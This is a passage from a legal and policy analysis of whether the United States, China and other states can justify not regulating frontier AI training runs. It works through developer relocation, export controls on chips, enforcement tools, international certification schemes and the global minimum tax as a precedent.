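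American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and to report serious incidents, but it does not require outside testing. Illinois has added its own law, SB 315. International law treats a country's states and provinces as part of the country, so these laws count as action by the United States. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker in Utah, told a panel in December that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. His reasoning is Ryngaert's argument applied within one country, although he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

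The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements.

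The case that the United States has failed starts from its ability to act. It cut off access to a frontier model in mid-June and restored it by 1 July, so it cannot plead a lack of capacity. Nor can it easily dismiss the danger, since the accord refers to biological and chemical threats. Yet the June order restricted who could use two models and did not stop Anthropic from training more capable ones. The order also weakens the argument from worldwide benefits, because it showed that Washington can take those benefits away from foreigners overnight.

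VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at a November summit in Shenzhen. He called the technology "almost completely good", though he said it had some bad elements and needed watching. His administration cannot justify its inaction by saying it is waiting for the kind of treaty it opposes.

The US government's appeal to rivalry is also not very consistent. Officials describe AI as a competition with China, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. But a government that was willing to sell its rival so much computing power is poorly placed to argue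 that the rivalry rules out an outside safety test.

The argument that this is a policy choice is stronger than it may look from abroad. The accord covers training as well as finished products, and the models most likely to escape the EU's AI Act are those a company keeps in-house. A commentary in Observer argues that executive powers let the US government respond within days to a threat that no rule covered, while the EU had to postpone parts of its law until December 2027. A government could reasonably prefer to try voluntary audits for a few months before writing a method into law.

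American voters have also started to decide the matter. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Among the bills the law firm says Congress may take up is the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two original sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. But Trump can veto any bill, and the firm considers the scope and timing of new laws uncertain.

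An election addresses Criddle's concern for American self-government, but it doesn't justify inaction to people in B, who had no vote and may be hurt before Congress agrees on anything. The FRONTIER Act also suggests that officials may not yet have clear legal power to stop a dangerous training run. That would not excuse the United States, because a state cannot justify a breach of international law by pointing to gaps in its own legislation.

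The United States clearly fails the equivalence test, because no federal rule requires its developers to do what they promised in the accord. The result is closer under the criminal court's test, because the government has examined the danger and begun to act on it. B would have a stronger claim that this effort was a sham if the companies missed their December and January dates, or if the auditors had no access to the models that matter.

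### China's rules by the same tests

China has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its 2023 rules on generative AI are binding, and officials enforce them. A company whose public chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. China therefore can't claim that it is unable to supervise its developers.

But the rules deal heavily with what chatbots tell people in China, and they expressly exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. They would not cover a dangerous training run for a model that stayed in-house. A government-backed safety framework from 2025 does discuss the loss of human control over AI, but it is voluntary. China would therefore also fail the equivalence test on the danger that matters most to people in B.

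China can more plausibly say it is waiting for an international agreement, since in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. This would be more convincing if China regulated training runs in the meantime. Talks between China and the United States can produce results, but so far these have been limited. VOA reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but the two governments left this out of their written statements.

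## Relocation to permissive jurisdictions

H could also argue that a safety rule would achieve nothing because its developer would leave. Suppose H required an outside test and the developer moved to R, a state with no such rule. H would lose jobs and tax revenue but still bear a quarter of the loss from any accident, and people in B would be no safer. H's government could reasonably conclude that keeping the industry was better.

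Companies also argue that regulation will push AI development elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this argument, reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to places with minimal oversight. Economists call it *leakage* when a regulated activity moves to a place with weaker rules, cancelling some or all of the rule's benefit.

If a home state doesn't regulate because it fears developers will relocate, it needs other states to help create a rule that applies wherever they go. Those states can help by refusing to admit models from any developer that skipped the required test. A home state that wants to regulate but fears relocation should welcome such conditions. If it opposes them too, that fear probably isn't its real reason for not regulating.

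This weakens H's complaint that B is interfering with how H handles the risk, since H has said it has no effective way to do so. But it doesn't give B authority over engineers in R, who could object to B's laws just as people in H could.

Governments have often extended their laws abroad for this reason. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe how a state regulates at home, and companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while still selling to the same customers. The state can tolerate the move or extend its law to cover it. For example, after an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give investigators emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which makes American companies hand over data wherever they keep it. But the United States had a much stronger link to Microsoft than B has to H's developer.

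### When moving pays

A developer gains from moving only if complying would cost more than the move itself plus the profit it would lose in markets that apply the rule to every seller, wherever the seller is based:

*cost of compliance > cost of moving + (share of profit from those markets × total profit)*

Suppose a developer makes $2 billion a year in profit, compliance costs $400 million a year, and moving costs $100 million a year when spread over time. These figures are invented. Moving saves $300 million a year, or 15% of profit, before any lost sales. The developer therefore stays if it earns more than 15% of its profit in markets that apply the rule.

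| States that apply the rule to every seller | Share of profit | Profit lost by moving | Net result of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0.5% | $10 million | $290 million gain |
| 20 states like B | 10% | $200 million | $100 million gain |
| 40 states like B | 20% | $400 million | $100 million loss |
| H alone, if it is a large market | 30% | $600 million | $300 million loss |

B alone can't keep the developer from moving, but a coalition can. It would need extra members, because 31 states like B supply 15.5% of the developer's profit, and moving would pay again if two of them left.

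The last row weakens H's excuse. If H is large, it can stop leakage on its own by applying its rule to models sold in H as well as to training runs there. A developer could then escape the rule only by giving up its customers in H. The excuse is much stronger for a small state that hosts a developer but buys little from it.

The threshold also depends on the cost of the rule. If compliance cost less than $100 million, moving would not save money even if no other state had a rule. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. No large developer would move to save €400,000. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on its models, 17% would be $170 million, and moving would stop saving money once 3.5% of its profit came from markets with the rule. But the 17% figure may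 not apply to the largest models, since much of the paperwork costs about the same for any model.

The condition leaves out some important cases. A developer that is still losing money has no current profit to protect, so the relevant profit is the one its investors expect. A developer that uses its model only internally may have no sales to lose. A company could also train a tested model for the coalition and a riskier one for everyone else.

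### Factories that moved

The clearest case of a polluting industry moving to a country with weaker rules is car battery recycling. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that airborne lead fell sharply near the affected American plants, most of which recycled batteries. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and Mexican recycling plants increased production relative to comparable industries. Birth outcomes worsened within two miles of those plants compared with areas slightly farther away.

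The American standard applied only to air in the United States, so a recycler in Mexico could recycle the same batteries without meeting it. Used batteries are also easy to transport, and Mexico borders the United States.

Most industries respond less strongly. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and compared those more and less affected by the Clean Air Act's amendments. The amendments led regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. But heavily regulated companies did not disproportionately increase their investment in developing countries, which one would expect them to do if they were looking for the weakest rules.

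Companies may find it easier to move within a country than to another one. The economist Michael Greenstone used 1.75 million observations of factories to compare American counties under strict air rules with counties under looser ones. Between 1972 and 1987, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. The country did not necessarily lose that many, because a job that moved from a strict county to a looser one widened the gap without reducing the national total.

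Dechezlepretre and Sato (2017) reviewed this literature in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* and concluded that environmental rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity and affect where companies put their plants, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. They found that these effects were small relative to general trends in production.

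In climate policy, leakage is the rise in emissions elsewhere that results from one country's cuts. *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data on plants in 140 countries and found an average leakage rate of 13% for steel and cement, meaning that emissions elsewhere rise by 13 tonnes for every 100 tonnes a country cuts. Carbon prices were low, averaging about $11 a tonne across the plants at the end of 2021, and many governments gave companies free emission allowances. A higher price without free allowances could drive more production abroad, as *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, also expects.

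*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, a broader OECD working paper, covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3%, but the average was 14% because leakage was much higher in some industries and in small open economies. The paper also reports that carbon taxes and emissions trading increase the carbon intensity of imports, whereas Teusch and colleagues found no sign that countries import more from dirtier producers.

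None of these average leakage rates is nearly high enough to cancel the benefit of a rule, but they are an imperfect guide to AI. They cover many plants and companies, whereas a single developer either moves its training run or keeps it at home, so the chance that it will move is more useful. In the running example, the world gains $600 million a year if the developer stays and takes precautions. If it moves to R, the world loses the $100 million moving cost and the danger stays the same. The rule is therefore worthwhile for the world unless the developer is more than about 86% likely to leave. That threshold would be lower if moving to R were likely to make the developer less careful.

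### Ships and their flags

A ship's legal home is far easier to change than a factory's. An owner can register a ship in another country and put it under that country's rules without moving the company's office or changing the ship's route. In 1922, an American company moved two passenger liners to the Panamanian register so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, mostly for owners elsewhere. Critics call these registries *flags of convenience*.

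The Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. But in 1999 the tribunal that hears disputes under the convention held that other states may not reject a ship's registration because they think the link is weak. If international law treated AI developers the same way, a company could choose which state regulates it merely by registering there.

States responded by regulating ships in their ports. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress required tankers trading with the United States to have double hulls, with older ships phased out. The rule applied whatever flag a tanker flew, so owners could not avoid it by registering their ships in Liberia. In 1992 governments adopted a similar rule for tankers worldwide.

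European port authorities have also coordinated their inspections since 1982, and they publish how often they detain each flag's ships. A poor record leads to more inspections and delays, which cost owners money. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have had good records in recent years, so a state that attracts ships with low taxes and easy registration need not remain lax about safety.

A tanker must enter a port to deliver its oil, so inspectors can look at its hull. But B's inspectors cannot learn from a model delivered over the internet how its developer guarded it during training.

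### What ties AI developers down

To stop H from being a home state, a developer must move its registration, its head office and its training run.

The training run may be the easiest of these to move, because a company can rent computing power abroad without sending its engineers there. Chinese companies have already done this to avoid American export controls. According to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*, they rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere that used American hardware not available for export to China. Those controls are a trade restriction, not a safety rule, but a developer could avoid a ban in H on untested training runs the same way.

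The United States responded with a rule based on who the customer is, in force since 19 November 2026. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers need an American licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in such a country, and customers that train models for these companies. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre starts using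 them for such a customer.

The rule concerns who gets computing power, not how safely they use it. The United States could write a safety rule in the same form, requiring suppliers to check that large customers had tested their models. B could copy the wording but couldn't make the rule effective, because it doesn't control a supply of chips that developers need.

The rule also gives American developers a reason to keep their headquarters in the United States. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exemption for qualifying users with an American headquarters or parent company. A developer that moved its head office to Singapore could lose that exemption.

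Even a data centre abroad often has an American operator. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, searched news reports, government announcements and industry sources for data centre projects in 193 countries. They found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
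|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Under the nationality principle, the United States may regulate American operators abroad, for instance by forbidding them to rent computing power for an untested training run. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States hosts 54% of the world's computing capacity. If American companies operated 48% of the rest, about three quarters of the world's capacity would be either on American territory or run by American operators.

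This estimate is very rough because Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing power, finished collecting data in 2024, and probably missed many Chinese facilities. A developer trying to escape American rules would look for exceptions, such as the more than $10 billion of projects the researchers found in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

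Electricity and construction also limit where a developer can go. Google announced in September 2026 that it would invest $15 billion in energy infrastructure and three data centres in Finland, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat*. A company with facilities on that scale can't cheaply abandon them. But it can build its next data centre elsewhere, so a rule might leave existing facilities in H while new ones go to R.

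There is less evidence about staff and investors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes testimony in which industry representatives warned of a "brain drain" to the United States, Dubai and other places that companies consider friendlier to innovation. Some engineers would follow a developer abroad, but others would take jobs with a competitor at home. The developer would also have to persuade investors that a licensing dispute with H was worth the disruption.

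### Threats, offers and a proposed tax

There is more evidence of AI companies threatening to leave a jurisdiction than of them leaving. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Yew and colleagues reported in 2025 that there was still little documentation of companies working around the Act, although most of its duties had not yet taken effect.

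Lancieri and colleagues also mention that Apple and Meta withheld AI models from Europe, but neither company moved its development, so these cases are not evidence of relocation.

Some companies choose where to operate based on local laws. According to Lancieri and colleagues, Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and offered the service in Europe. The company behind the AI agent Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. It had built its product largely on other companies' models, so moving was easier than it would be for a company that trains its own large models.

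Host governments can make moving more attractive. Lancieri and colleagues describe how technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports to Ireland, which gave the Irish government a reason to keep taxes and regulation light while other EU countries bore some of the losses. R could make the same bargain with H's developer, especially if R bore little of the accident risk.

Australia is courting American AI companies while it prepares mandatory safety standards, so governments that want data centres do not always offer weak rules. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, argues that companies want facilities outside the United States partly so that their infrastructure isn't all in one place. Residents may be less welcoming than their government. Information Age reports that a Queensland data centre planned with Anthropic as its main tenant drew 595 public submissions that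 opposed the project or asked for a delay.

Opposition to data centres is also strong in the United States. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) reports that voters favoured limits on them in 53 of 54 local ballot measures. Residents' concerns include utility bills, water use and the character of their communities. Companies also build abroad to obey local data storage laws and reduce delays for distant customers. A new data centre in another country is therefore poor evidence that its owner is avoiding safety rules.

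On 20 November 2026, President Trump said he would impose a "tremendous tax" on American companies that built data centres abroad, because China would otherwise "take all of them". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he gave no details of how the tax would work and had not yet discussed it with his officials. The tax may never be enacted. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* notes that only Congress can impose taxes, and Democrats will control both houses from January 2027.

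Still, in the invented example, a tax of $300 million a year on computing abroad would raise the cost of moving to $400 million, the same as the cost of compliance. The developer would then save nothing by moving, even if no other state applied the safety rule. A government that believes such a tax can keep data centres at home cannot easily argue to foreigners that safety rules would inevitably drive them away.

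### Computing at sea and in orbit

A developer that put its computers on a ship to avoid having a home state would still have one, because the ship's flag state would be the home state of any training run on board. A fixed platform within 200 nautical miles of shore would fall under the coastal state's jurisdiction over commercial installations. In 2000 a company called HavenCo used Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast, to offer computer hosting beyond the reach of ordinary law. It attracted few customers and failed within a few years.

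Computing in orbit is still experimental. In 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 chip and trained a very small language model on it. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and states must authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. Only a state involved in the launch may register the satellite, which limits the states a developer can choose from. A small state could still qualify by arranging a launch from another country, but it would then have a clearer duty to supervise the training run than most states have for training on land.

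### When relocation excuses inaction

The excuse that developers would relocate is weakest for the United States, which has a large market for AI, controls exports of the most important chips, and can regulate the American companies that operate data centres abroad. It could make leaving very expensive for a developer that wanted to avoid a safety test. China also has a large market and has shown that it will regulate AI services offered to its public.

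A small state with one foreign-owned data centre has a much better excuse for not regulating. Its customers supply little of the developer's profit, and the developer may already have facilities elsewhere. If the state acted alone, it could easily lose the data centre without making anyone safer. This excuse covers only rules expensive enough to make the developer leave, so the state should still impose cheap ones, such as a duty to report accidents.

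Even a small state would need evidence that the developer was likely to relocate. When the environmental group Urgenda sued to make the Netherlands cut its emissions faster, the government argued that stricter climate policy could push companies abroad. A Dutch appeals court rejected that argument in 2018 because the government had not shown that this would happen.

A better argument for making the first rules modest is that H can inspect the data centre and stop a dangerous training run while the developer stays, but would lose much of that power if the developer left. H might therefore sensibly start with inspections and accident reports and postpone the $400 million precautions. But people in B would benefit from the developer's staying only if H used those powers. H could also pass the stricter rule now, to take effect once states supplying more than 15% of the developer's profit had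 adopted it for their own markets.

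## Enforcement and retaliation

A coalition's market rule can keep the developer in H only if the developer expects the members to enforce it. B's parliament can write a rule for a training run in H, but B can't enforce it there without H's consent. H's courts probably wouldn't help, because courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. Courts more readily enforce foreign judgments that award damages to private victims, but B has no victims before an accident.

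B's enforcement therefore depends on what the developer owns, sells or needs within B's reach. Krisch (2022) argues in *Jurisdiction Unbound* that many states can now claim jurisdiction over international business, but in practice a few powerful countries set and implement the rules. Much the same is true of AI, although some fairly small states control a few useful means of enforcement.

### Market bans and fines

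Any state can ban a model from its own market by ordering internet providers, app stores and local companies not to supply it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training. Those changes were cheap, whereas the precautions B would demand cost $400 million a year. The developer makes only $10 million a year in B, so it would probably accept the ban.

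A fine works only if the developer has money or property that B can reach. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from pictures on the internet, has no office in the EU. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it a total of more than €90 million, and the company called the Dutch fine unenforceable. The largest AI developers have offices and many customers in Europe, so the European Commission's power to fine them is a more serious threat.

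Brazil's Supreme Court also had leverage, through local assets and market access, when it blocked the social network X in August 2024 for refusing to suspend accounts and appoint a legal representative. The court took about 18 million reais (roughly $3 million) from the Brazilian bank accounts of X and of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls. X complied, and the court restored access in October. Complying hurt X far less than losing access to Brazil's more than 200 million people would have.

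### Cloud providers and customers

B can also impose duties on companies that do business with the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers secure AI systems, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify what those customers are doing, and cut off customers who break the rules. Providers can use the billing records and basic technical data they already hold to measure how much computing power a customer uses, and probably to tell whether it is training a large model.

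However, providers can't currently confirm that a customer ran a particular safety test without seeing the customer's code and data. A provider could notice that a training run was large enough for B's rule to apply, but it would need a certificate from the outside tester to know whether the developer had complied. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI work will move to places with less oversight unless many countries adopt such duties.

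Most states would struggle to use this method on a data centre in H. B could regulate a provider that is based in B and operates in H, but few such providers exist. Richardson and colleagues surveyed data centre projects outside the United States and found that operators from countries other than the United States, China and the host state ran 12% of the projects but accounted for almost none of the total value.

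Duties on customers do not require such a company. B can forbid its banks, hospitals and ministries to use models from developers that skipped the test. The developer loses only the revenue from those customers, but the ban keeps B's essential services from depending on a model that nobody outside the developer has checked.

### Chips and lithography machines

Some small and medium-sized states control supplies that every large developer needs. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory used with them. Each of these states may attach conditions to exports from its own territory. The Dutch government could, for example, refuse export licenses for machines going to chipmakers that supply developers of untested models.

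Refusing to sell lithography machines to a home state would reduce its chip supply only after some years, and the chips it already has would keep working. The supplier states also depend on the likely home states. ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan relies on American weapons. The Netherlands has restricted ASML's sales to China, but largely because the United States urged it to, so this is better evidence that a supplier can act alongside a great power than against one.

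A Dutch dispute with China shows the risk of retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China stopped exports of Nexperia chips from its territory, European carmakers ran short, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

### Arrests

A state can arrest foreigners who enter its territory if its criminal law validly covers what they did abroad. In 2006 American police arrested David Carruthers, the British head of an online betting company, while he was changing planes in Dallas on his way to Costa Rica. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, who runs the messaging service Telegram. A month later Telegram announced that if it received a valid legal request, it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke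 its rules.

Arrests can therefore influence a company, but B would have to wait for the right person to visit. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so neither H nor most other states would hand over an engineer for skipping a test that only B requires. H might also retaliate against B's citizens. In 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the United States' request. China detained two Canadians within days and held them until her release in 2021.

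An arrest would also be the harshest way to apply B's law, because it would punish an engineer for work that was lawful in H.

### Certifying countries

B would have much more leverage if it acted with other states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to write the organisation's safety standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. The standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 computing operations, for the companies that train them, and for large data centres.

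Participating states would then ban imports of goods developed with AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI supplies to those countries. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the scheme and that others would join to keep their trade.

The import ban would give states without AI developers leverage over H because AI models are only a small part of what they buy from it. Suppose B spends $20 million a year on H's models and $500 million on cars, medicines and software that H's companies design with AI. The developer could do without B's $20 million, but the ban would also hurt carmakers and drug companies, which could press H's government to regulate. The ban could also cover a model that a company never sells but uses to design products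 for export.

The proposal would also let a country keep its certificate only if its own law contained the trade bans, so each member would enforce them by default instead of leaving enforcement to others. States that could not supervise their developers could ask the organisation to monitor those developers, but would still impose any penalties themselves.

A customs officer enforcing the ban cannot tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified model helped design its brakes. Trager and colleagues mention records that follow a product from its origin to its buyer, like those for sustainably grown timber, but an engineer can consult a model over the internet without leaving any trace in the car. The ban would also deprive people in B of $500 million worth of goods they wanted.

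It is also unclear who would write the standards. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Reserved seats might persuade H to join, but they would give H more influence than B over how much danger B has to accept.

The proposal's largest difficulty is that it presumes states with advanced AI have already begun to regulate it. Unless the United States adopts a binding federal rule, members would have to ban a large part of American exports or make an exception for them. Trager and colleagues recognise that the scheme could collapse if a few important markets left.

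Similar schemes have changed countries' laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries whose controls are weak. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, although they caution that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen. The G7, a group of seven large economies, created the task force, whose lists mostly put pressure on weaker states. Its record is evidence that large markets can discipline small ones, but B would need a coalition strong enough to discipline a large market.

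### The global minimum tax

The closest working precedent comes from tax. More than 140 jurisdictions agreed to a global minimum tax on large multinational companies, known as Pillar Two, and many began applying it in 2024. It sets a minimum rate of 15% on a company's profits in each country. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Package* explains that states may collect any missing tax in a fixed order:

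- The state where the company made the profit has the first claim, through a *domestic top-up tax*.
- If that state doesn't collect, the parent company's home state may do so.
- If neither collects, the *undertaxed-profits rule* lets other states where the group operates collect the tax from its local subsidiaries.

The undertaxed-profits rule in the 15% global minimum tax works almost exactly like subsidiary jurisdiction. Suppose a company based in H makes $1 billion there and pays $50 million in tax. The minimum would be $150 million, so the shortfall is $100 million (ignoring an allowance for wages and equipment). If H doesn't collect it, the states with the rule divide it among themselves, half according to where the group's employees work and half according to where its physical assets are. Suppose only B and C have the rule, and B has 10% of the group's employees in those two states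 and 30% of its physical assets there. B then collects 20%, or $20 million, and C collects $80 million.

If B repealed its rule, C would collect the whole $100 million. B therefore loses money by leaving enforcement to others, the opposite of its position when deciding whether to regulate a training run. H also has an incentive to act, because the company will pay the same amount either way and H could keep the money by taxing the company first.

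States could design a similar charge for AI. In the relocation example, 40 states like B supply a fifth of the developer's profit, or $400 million a year. They could jointly charge the developer the $400 million it saves by skipping precautions. Each would receive $10 million, ten times what B expects to gain from the precautions, so they would have a good reason to enforce the rule. But they couldn't charge more, because the developer would then lose less by leaving their markets. They would also have to decide what counts as adequate precautions, which is harder than calculating a tax rate from a company's accounts.

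The American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce (AmFree), a business group, sued in Belgium in June 2024, arguing that the undertaxed-profits rule lacks a proper connection to the profits it taxes. According to Mondaq's *Belgian Constitutional Court Allows Landmark UTPR Case (Pillar Two) To Continue*, AmFree objects that a Belgian subsidiary may owe tax on profits that another company made abroad, even though it doesn't control that company and will never receive those profits. AmFree also objects that the tax could exceed the subsidiary's own profits. Belgium could answer that it collects only from a company in Belgium and uses foreign facts to calculate the amount, which is another example of territorial extension.

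In July 2025 Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the rule is compatible with EU law and customary international law, and in September 2026 it allowed the case to continue. According to Mondaq's *Pillar Two And The EU Law Challenges*, a hearing was expected before the end of 2026. If AmFree wins, only ten jurisdictions might still apply the rule, including Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia. The Court of Justice has accepted a territorial argument for charging airlines for whole flights, so AmFree may have a better chance with its claim that the tax violates the right to property.

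### The exemption for American companies

American politicians acted before the judges ruled. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the United States would not follow the agreement the Biden administration had made. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill containing Section 899, which would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from countries with an undertaxed-profits rule or a digital services tax. The increase would have been five percentage points a year, up to 20 points. On 28 June the G7 governments agreed to exempt American corporate groups from the parts of Pillar Two that reach beyond a state's own territory. Congress then dropped Section 899.

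The wider group of countries negotiating through the OECD still had to accept the exemption. According to A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax*, some EU governments were still objecting in December, but the countries reached a deal on 5 January 2026. Since the start of 2026, multinationals with an American parent have been able to opt out of both the home-state tax and the undertaxed-profits rule. Grant Thornton's *OECD side-by-side Pillar 2* notes that the full rules still apply to them for 2024 and 2025.

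According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the official justification is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. Other countries can apply for the same treatment. To qualify, they need a corporate tax rate of at least 20% and a domestic minimum tax of at least 15%, among other conditions. Only the United States had qualified as of January 2026. Skadden's *OECD Publishes Pillar Two* (2026) mentions a review by 2029 that could change the arrangement.

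The exemption resembles Ryngaert's restraint of equivalence. But the American tax on foreign profits averages them across countries, so a company can offset profits in a tax haven against heavily taxed profits elsewhere. Pillar Two set a minimum for each country partly to prevent this. And the other governments accepted the American system only after Congress had threatened their companies. The voluntary White House accord on AI could gain recognition abroad in the same way.

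American companies must still pay domestic top-up taxes on profits they make in countries that levy such taxes. Mondaq's *The New Pillar Two Framework* predicts that these taxes will become the main way of enforcing the global minimum tax in most cases.

### Blocking statutes

H could go further and forbid its developer to obey B. States have passed such *blocking statutes* mainly against American law. A British act of 1980 lets the government prohibit compliance with foreign trade measures and lets British businesses recover part of the triple damages they have paid in American antitrust cases. Since 1996 an EU regulation has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. China adopted rules in 2021 that let its government forbid compliance with foreign laws whose extraterritorial reach it considers unjustified.

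Blocking laws, which forbid companies to comply with certain foreign laws, often fail to protect those companies from a more powerful state. In 2018 the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, and the EU added them to the list covered by its blocking regulation. Total, Siemens and other European companies still left Iran or cut back their business there, because losing access to American customers and banks would have cost them more than a European penalty. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that judges should consider such losses before forcing a company to keep an Iranian customer.

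A blocking statute would work much better for H against B than against the EU. The developer has its staff, data centre and many of its customers in H, so it would obey H and give up its sales in B. If H used such a law against the EU, its developer could lose a large market. H might still forbid compliance with only the part of the foreign rule it most disliked, such as a requirement to give foreign inspectors access to the model.

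### The American response to EU digital rules

The United States has mostly used trade and visas to resist European rules for technology companies. In February 2025 Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries that imposed digital services taxes, fines or regulations on American companies. In August he threatened additional tariffs and limits on chip exports. After the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September for abusing its position in online advertising, he threatened a formal trade investigation.

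The dispute escalated in December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American companies to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped create the Digital Services Act.

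The US government also objected to the EU's AI rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. In April the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission criticising its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the code anyway, and the duties on these models took effect on schedule in August 2025. The EU later postponed other parts of the AI Act, but the Commission cited late technical standards as a main reason, so the delay is weak evidence that American pressure worked.

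Tariff threats became somewhat less credible in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court held that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. But other American trade laws still allow tariffs, some only after an investigation.

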